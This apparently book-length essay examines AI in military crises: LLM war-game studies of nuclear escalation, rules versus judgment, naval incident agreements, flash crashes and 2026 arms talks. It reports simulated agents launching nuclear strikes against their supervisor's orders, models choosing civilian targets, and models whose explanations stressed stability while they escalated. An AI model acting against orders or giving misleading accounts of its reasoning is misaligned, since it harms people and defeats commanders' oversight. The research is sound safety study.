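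Language models come closer to judgment. A staff can give one a standard in plain words, such as "protect the base without widening the war", and describe a situation no planner anticipated. The model will recommend something and give reasons, though those reasons may not match what produced the answer. Unlike Petrov, it can be tested on thousands of invented crises before a real one. If it responded consistently and sensibly, its owners would have judgment they had sampled in advance, which no army has ever had. Several research groups have now run such tests.

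### The first simulated crises and the human comparisons

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that drew wide attention to the subject. In each run, one language model played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models of that period in three starting situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 150. They scored every action, from −2 for disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

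All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over a run. The sudden rises in escalation followed no pattern the researchers could predict. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear choices were rare. The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. No headquarters would sensibly adopt such a version, and all five models are long out of date, so the study now matters mainly for its method, which others copied.

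It also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving more than 100 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then having language models simulate the same players. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that the models failed to reflect differences between opponents in any meaningful way. The US-China game offered no nuclear options, so it doesn't bear directly on the most alarming results elsewhere.

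Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared newer models with graduate students in policy and business programs. Student groups had played governments, companies and agencies in four crises: the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The researchers gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of 63 decisions in the first round, and in 16 to 33 percent of 45 decisions in the second.

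Each menu had three to six actions, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students about as often as random choice would. This doesn't make the models' choices bad, since a second group of students might have disagreed with the first almost as often. The study didn't measure that. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, and the students were in the middle of the range. The models' explanations still emphasized stability and cooperation, so a staff officer who read only the explanations could have missed the escalation.

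### A model that was restrained until the deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of the nuclear experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Then each side simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, and the action did not have to match the stated intention.

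The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Players saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each action a number for analysis, with 450 for the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents and unauthorized acts.

Nine games had no stated deadline and could last 40 turns. The scenario set a time limit in the other 12. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two settings.

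| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record against the other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | 17% | All |
| Games in which it reached all-out war | None | 2, both through the accident rule |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and showed it, even while losing. In one game with a deadline, it chose an action rated 80 on turn 18 and one rated 725, a broad campaign of nuclear strikes, on turn 19. The accident rule then turned the strikes into all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 never chose it. Gemini chose it once.

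The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. However, the deadline games also used different stories, including a threat to the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, and a player might reasonably fight harder in those. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them, and would be easy to do.

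The result should still worry testers, because anyone who had run only the open-ended games would have described GPT-5.2 as too cautious and been wrong about every deadline game. Payne suspects that training on human preferences gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a firm prohibition, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can establish this.

The other two models were not restrained in either setting. In 95 percent of the games, at least one player used battlefield nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. However, the games had winners and losers, and the briefings put pressure on the players. One told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile called for a high tolerance of risk. A model that fights hard under such instructions may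 be playing the role it was given.

### Fewer than 50 words of instruction

Briefings can reduce a model's tendency to escalate as well as increase it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B, and the calm starting situation. They changed one thing at a time and ran each version ten times.

Some versions added a passage of fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. One passage summarized research on escalation. Another told the model to write private thoughts about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response, and a third told it to write them about strategies for de-escalation. Other versions lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is.

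| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research added | Less than a point lower | −8% |
| Thoughts on balancing risks added | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation added | 2.76 | −57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

With the de-escalation passage, nuclear actions fell to zero from an average of 0.08 per nation per run, or about six across the ten runs of eight nations. This is encouraging, but ten runs are thin evidence. By the same calculation that testers use for trials without failures, the result is consistent with nuclear use in as many as 26 percent of runs.

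Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature, because users with no technical background can restrain them. The experiment supports the narrower point that casual use exaggerates the danger, but it measured only escalation, not whether the nations achieved their objectives. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. A lower average escalation score doesn't show that a model can tell when restraint is right, which is what a commander wants.

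If a passage that short can halve escalation, a different one could raise it, and in a crisis the person typing may be tired, angry or sure of what the enemy intends. The routine therefore depends partly on who writes the instructions, so an examiner should ask to see the exact text and find out who may change it.

### Rewording and asking again

The largest study of this sensitivity so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the decision-maker's country and adding sentences to raise the pressure. They put each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force,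 and threatening or using nuclear force.

Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either one ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased this share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The country being advised made a larger difference: averaged over the models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

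That last result does not match a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, which used older models and 400 scenarios and found the most aggressive choices when models played the United States or Britain. The two studies measured different things, and differences between countries may reflect their real doctrines. In one small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, a staff that had learned from the 2025 study which countries made models most aggressive would have learned little about the newer models.

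Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. The 43 percent figure makes the answers look less consistent than they were, since a model that gave its most common answer just under 85 percent of the time on every prompt would also be unanimous on only 43 percent of them. The 24 percent figure is more serious, because an adviser that sometimes recommends a nuclear threat and sometimes does not, on the same facts, is inconsistent on the most important part of the question.

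A user could remove most of this variation by lowering the temperature from 1, the setting used in the study. The model would then usually give the same answer to the same prompt, but it would not be predictable, because it might answer a paraphrase differently. Other researchers have found that rewording a crisis changes what models decide, and one found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Consistent answers are not necessarily cautious either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

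Jensen and colleagues say they have no human baseline, so nobody knows how often five experts would agree on these scenarios, or how consistently one expert would answer on five different days. Multiple choice is also very different from how a staff works. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models picked it 19 percent of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Scale AI, which co-wrote the study, has an interest in the subject because it sells language models to the Pentagon, although the results are generally unfavorable to such models.

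### From adviser to weapon

None of these experiments involved a weapon. A missile's recognition network does not assess escalation, and the agent that flew the X-62A in mock dogfights took no instructions in words. The results apply to staffs that use language models to analyze a crisis or draft options, as some already do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for such work, including Thunderforge, a project to draft operational plans and war-game them automatically for commands in Europe and the Pacific. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but those pledges do not cover who prepares the options.

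Drinkall separates three roles: a chatbot that advises, a system that proposes actions but cannot carry them out, and an agent with authority to act. The same tendency has different consequences in each role. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The civilian harm the models accepted rose as the conflicts went on. If a system only proposes targets, an officer might catch a school on the list, but an agent with authority to act would attack it.

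A system with authority to act might also disobey. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which simulated agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the problem. A system that only advises cannot disobey in this way because it cannot launch weapons.

Models used as advisers have a subtler effect because officers usually ask them only once. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. Two headquarters that each ask it the same question once will get conflicting advice 32 percent of the time, and each will see only a single, well-argued recommendation. A staff can reduce this danger by asking every important question many times, in several wordings, with and without a deadline, and showing the commander how much the answers vary. There is no time to do this with a weapon that must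 act within seconds.

### A rule that is wrong but known

The best argument for rules is that people can find mistakes in them before a crisis and see departures from them during one. The hijacking protocol was wrong in every respect that mattered, but its assumptions were written down, so a skeptical reader could have challenged them. When Arnold launched the fighters without approval, he knew which approval he lacked and said he would get it later. Other units can plan around a rule even when they dislike it. A learned policy has no text, so nobody can deliberately depart from it as Arnold did. A crew that trusts someone's judgment has nothing to compare it with until the results are known.

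The main argument for judgment is that no one has written rules for the crises that matter most. The passengers of Flight 93 took about half an hour to reject the decades-old assumption that they should cooperate with hijackers. No process for revising written procedures could have worked in that time. People using judgment can also consider facts that no author of a rule thought relevant, as Petrov did when he took account of the number of missiles reported. Rules make behavior more predictable, but that is little help when following them leads to disaster.

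Whether rules or judgment works better depends partly on what share of crises planners can foresee. Suppose rules produce the right action in 99 percent of foreseen crises and 20 percent of unforeseen ones, while crews relying on judgment act correctly in 90 and 70 percent. Rules then do better overall if planners foresee more than about 85 percent of crises. Nobody knows the real figures, and planners are poor judges of their own foresight because they cannot list the crises they have missed.

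The two cases suggest that a more practical dividing line is whether anyone can undo the action. Arnold's fighters could have turned around and landed if the report had been false. Petrov feared that nobody could correct him if he was wrong, but on Podvig's account the Soviet system would have waited for explosions whatever he reported. In both cases people used judgment while a mistake could still be corrected. Forces can give crews wide discretion over launching fighters, raising an alert or questioning a warning, and keep firm rules for firing on an airliner or releasing a nuclear weapon. Those firm rules should specify when force is forbidden and who alone may lift the ban, and should never require anyone to fire automatically.

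For now, language models belong only in decisions that can be reversed. Experiments show that their recommendations can change when testers alter a deadline or a sentence, or run the model again, and testers have tried them only on invented crises. A model can still help a staff by suggesting an option nobody had considered, as long as someone is free to reject it and has time to do so.

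## Anticipating the other side's routine

A firm rule against firing on airliners protects more people when the other side knows about it. In a crisis, each force has to predict its opponent's routines as well as its own. Even a routine that one side understands perfectly can start a fight if the other side guesses wrong about what it will do.

### How rivals learn a written routine

Foreign staffs can read some American routines directly, because the United States publishes Directive 3000.09 and summaries of its presidents' guidance on nuclear weapons. Rivals also learn routines by watching, as the Serbian battery did with the F-117 flights. A captain who shadows the same fleet for months learns how close its ships will come and which of their threats are routine.

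Governments can also tell each other what their forces will do. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington informed Moscow that American ships would drop small practice charges to signal submerged submarines to surface. The Soviet navy apparently never passed this on to its submarines. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, writes that on October 27, 1962, the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 took the charges for an attack. They had been out of contact with their command for two days, in temperatures of up to 45 degrees Celsius. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and by Leys's account the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented its use by refusing his consent. Accounts of the argument on board differ, but the crew surfaced without firing.

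### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and practiced attacking them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks that March, according to *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972.

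Pedrozo (2012) describes the rules of the Incidents at Sea agreement in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not hinder a formation or a carrier launching aircraft. Nobody may simulate an attack, launch an object toward a passing ship or light up its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side gives advance notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. The navies also use standard code signals. According to FAS's *Incidents at Sea*, "UY2" means a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3" means it received a signal but did not understand it.

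These rules covered only what crews did when they met, and they did not reveal either navy's war plans. The ban on mock attacks was especially useful because a captain who sees them every week has trouble recognizing a real one.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations were improving at the time, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop. Better evidence comes from a tense period, the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

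The agreement also gave the navies a yearly meeting to discuss violations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight violations around one of its ships in the Barents Sea and considered postponing that year's meeting. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser objected because the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. The navies kept these meetings out of the press. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a Soviet admiral admitted at one of them that a pilot had broken the agreement.

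The agreement has not prevented every dangerous encounter. In April 2016, for example, two Russian attack aircraft flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. During the negotiations, the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances but the Americans insisted on general standards of conduct, so the text uses the phrase "well clear" without giving a number. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests reconsidering fixed distances, since crews can now measure them easily and may otherwise have to guess whether a low pass shows hostile intent. The case for fixed distances is stronger with machines, because an engineer cannot code "well clear" without choosing a number, and the two sides may choose different ones.

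Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China. A navy-to-navy agreement would not cover cargo ships, and two of the vessels that blocked the American surveillance ship Impeccable in 2009 were cargo ships. The two governments also disagree about which military activities the law allows off China's coast. An agreement on procedures evidently helps only if it binds the crews who meet and both governments want those meetings to be uneventful.

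### What carries over to a learned policy

A learned policy has no text for its owner to publish. A rival's officers would learn little from published weights, but its engineers would gain a copy to practice against. Leys, citing Paul Scharre, notes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. An owner can, however, publish the coded limits around the policy, such as where and when a drone may attack.

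Observing a device helps predict its behavior only until the next update. Retraining the patrol-boat device to notice slow boats, for example, also made it warn faster craft much farther out. A foreign captain who had passed at five kilometers 50 times without a warning would suddenly get one, and might conclude that the other government had become more hostile. Crews change too, but usually a few people at a time, whereas an update can change every boat in a fleet overnight.

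Agreements carry over best to learned policies if they govern visible conduct. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for a neural network. Verifying compliance with the 1972 agreement doesn't require one, because a captain with a camera can record a mock attack whether a pilot or a network is flying the aircraft.

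CNAS (2021) proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, along with markings that would let crews recognize such systems. Signals would also have to change. An uncrewed boat that ignores a signal looks hostile, so a hand-coded part of its software could at least reply "ZL3" (received but not understood). The agreement's yearly meeting would be harder to reproduce. An owner could replay the logged inputs of a disputed encounter, but could not promise that retraining would stop one practice without altering others. The owner could more reliably promise a new outer limit on the system's behavior.

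Leys suggests that an autonomous weapon should sometimes have to take the first hit before firing back. A rival could easily understand this rule, and it would suit a swarm of cheap drones, though not a crewed ship that one missile could sink. It would also encourage an enemy to destroy drones one at a time, so their owner would have to decide how many losses to accept.

### When two acceptable routines meet

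In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon offered the same out-of-print textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's copy and resell it. If the other price had stayed fixed, either rule would have changed its own price once and stopped. Together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27, in every round. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, and the textbook's price reached $23.7 million.

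A few ordinary rules could produce a military version. Suppose one country's patrol drones approach unidentified vessels to within two kilometers to photograph them, and attack any radar that locks on to them for firing. Another country's uncrewed boats lock their radar on any drone within three kilometers as a warning. The first country tested its drones against fishing boats, and the second tested its boats against drones that turn away. Both systems passed, but the first time they meet, the boat locks on at three kilometers and the drone attacks.

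Anyone who could read both sets of rules could find this flaw in minutes, but neither country has the other's rules. If both systems ran learned policies, engineers with access to both would still have to run them against each other in many simulated meetings to find such a flaw. A force can approximate this by testing its own system against invented opponents with a wide range of habits, including ones that seem unreasonable.

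### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Stock markets provide the best-documented case of automated routines interacting at high speed. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The table draws on the US regulators' report, which is quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

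| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of the total, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1 percent of the morning's level, and the exchange's safeguard pauses trading for five seconds |
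| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The contracts are almost back to their earlier price |

The selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But the fast traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Their 27,000 trades raised the program's quota by about 2,430 contracts, although the traders had bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

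Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the fast traders' behavior and price changes was the same during the crash as in the previous three days. Someone who had studied those traders all week could have described their routine correctly and still failed to predict the crash. The intermediary traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

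Researchers still dispute how much the selling program contributed to the flash crash of May 6, 2010. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. His false orders make the case more relevant to armed forces, whose opponents also send false signals.

The exchange could pause every participant at once, and exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades. Nobody can pause two hostile forces at once or cancel their strikes afterward. Each side can pause only its own weapons, and may hesitate to do so while the other side's are still firing.

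### RAND's war game

Scholars call the military equivalent a "flash war", as does CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. No such war is known to have happened, so the evidence comes from war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a game held by the think tank RAND about a future crisis in East Asia, in which the United States, China and their neighbors had many autonomous systems. Players switched systems to autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

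The game is weak evidence about how machines behave, because human players decided what the imagined machines would do. It was also a single game with one set of players, and Wong and colleagues recommend games on more scenarios. It is better evidence about commanders, who may hand control to machines to look tough.

That move resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who turns away loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that the first cannot turn. Suppose the rival loses 100 points in a collision, loses 10 if it alone turns away, and gains 10 if it holds course while the machine turns. If both turn away, neither gains or loses. The rival does better to hold its course whenever it thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that the machine will hold.

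An owner can publish a coded rule that its machine will never turn away, and a rival who believes the rule will give way. If the machine follows a learned policy instead, the rival can judge it only by past encounters. A rival that has seen the machine turn away in all of 40 peacetime encounters can be 95 percent confident that it holds course no more than about 7 percent of the time, so the rival will hold its own course. But if the crisis looks different from those encounters to the machine's sensors, the machine may hold course too. The owner has then given up control without gaining the advantage of a known commitment.

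### Whether leaders can still hold back

CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that such fears are exaggerated. It finds that few wars began without leaders' authorization, because leaders choose how to answer an incident and often choose restraint. Kennedy chose restraint after the loss of the U-2 in 1962. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone attack killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel, but neither attack led to full-scale war.

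Other cases support this view. A Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two governments negotiated the American crew's release in 11 days. In 1988 Iran's leaders called the Vincennes's attack on an airliner deliberate, but no war with the United States followed. The loss of a drone may be easier to forgive. The Forge, an Australian military journal, describes research by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which war game players retaliated less aggressively after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

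The argument still holds if a weapon fires a single shot before leaders learn of an event, since they can decide afterwards to treat it as a mistake. It weakens if many shots come before the first report. The border patrols that copied each other acted once a day, so a capital that heard within hours could step in after one shot. If two batteries answered each other every 20 seconds and news took ten minutes to reach the capital, they could exchange fire 30 times before leaders there knew. Leaders could still stop, but only by accepting far greater losses without knowing whether the other side had intended them.

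The historical record comes almost entirely from crises in which people, rather than machines, fired nearly every shot. It shows that leaders usually want to hold back, which is reassuring, but it does not show that they will always have the chance to.

If both batteries had the limit suggested earlier, two launches in ten minutes without a new order, they could fire at most four missiles before the report arrived. If both governments knew about the limit, each would know that a third launch from the other side required someone's decision. An enemy could exploit a known limit by sending three missiles, so a government might disclose its limit only for places where it expects incidents rather than a massed attack.

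### Talks in late 2026

Governments had agreed on very little of this by early December 2026. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members met in Geneva from November 16. The meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding.

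Some ideas from these talks would help rivals anticipate each other. In 2023 the convention's expert group said that states must, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's target types and the duration, area and scale of its operations. Limits on time and area would help an opponent most, because a learned recognizer makes the target type hard to state. But a limit helps a rival only if the state that sets it discloses it, and the Geneva decision requires no disclosure.

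The clearest commitment on nuclear weapons is still the pledge that people will decide whether to use them, which Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in November 2024. Fujimoto and Benz note that the United States plans to integrate nuclear command and communications into a wider network that uses AI to interpret incoming information. Nuclear powers appear to have no agreement on AI in the steps before that decision. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

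Older arrangements are more concrete. gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed on February 5 to restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in the autumn of 2021. Under a 1988 agreement, they also notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often fail. One option they give is to extend an international code on launch notices to cruise missiles.

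A launch notice works whatever software a warning center uses, because the crew can compare an alarm with the schedule. But the notice has to reach the crew. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the message never got to the radar operators. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin.
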